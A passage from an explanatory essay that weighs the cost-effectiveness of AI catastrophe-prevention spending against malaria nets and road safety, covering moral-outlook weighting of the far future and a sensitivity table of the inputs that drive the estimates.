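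The program passes the government's test comfortably, although the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgment. It compares less well with charity. Worldwide, reducing the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 points saves five million expected lives, at $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points lowers that to $16,000, still about three times GiveWell's highest figure. The AI part of the program is cheaper, at up to $10 billion, and would save lives at $5,000 each if it alone reduced the risk by 0.04 points. The case for the program is strong for a government that would otherwise spend the money on road safety, but a donor choosing between it and malaria nets would need a more optimistic estimate.

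AI risk also lowers the value of alternatives to safety work, such as malaria nets. Most of the value of saving a young child comes from the decades that follow, so a catastrophe in 2040 would erase much of it. But a 5% chance of such a catastrophe reduces the expected benefit of malaria nets by less than 5%, which is too little to change the comparison. Only a large chance of an early catastrophe would make malaria nets a poor choice.

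Rethink Priorities launched a fund in 2026 that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its researchers doubt that anyone can be confident enough in one cause to give it everything, and additional money does less good as a cause receives more of it. They score each option under 14 moral outlooks, some of which ignore the far future. Preventing extinction scores far above most alternatives under an outlook that gives even modest weight to events more than 500 years from now. A donor's ranking can therefore depend more on how much weight they give the far future than on any forecast about AI.

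### The inputs that matter most

The following illustrative ranges show how much the value of a safety team changes when one input varies and the others stay the same.

| Input | Range | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within two centuries | 35% to 95% | 2.7 times |
| Timing, with the two-century chance fixed | Carla's forecast to Ben's | 4.4 times |
| Chance of catastrophe if the problem is unsolved | 1% to 20% | 20 times |
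| Team's addition to the chance of a solution | 0.003 to 0.3 percentage points | 100 times, and the true effect could be negative |
| Cost of saving a life with the same money elsewhere | $5,000 to $7 million | 1,400 times |
| Lives at stake | 8 billion to 10¹⁶ | 1.25 million times |

For someone who gives AGI only a 1% chance, raising that estimate to 95% would make the team 95 times as valuable. For people who already think AGI is fairly likely, the estimate matters less than anything else in the table. A donor with that view would learn more from evidence that past safety work had changed what a company built or released than from a better forecast of whether AGI will exist by 2226.
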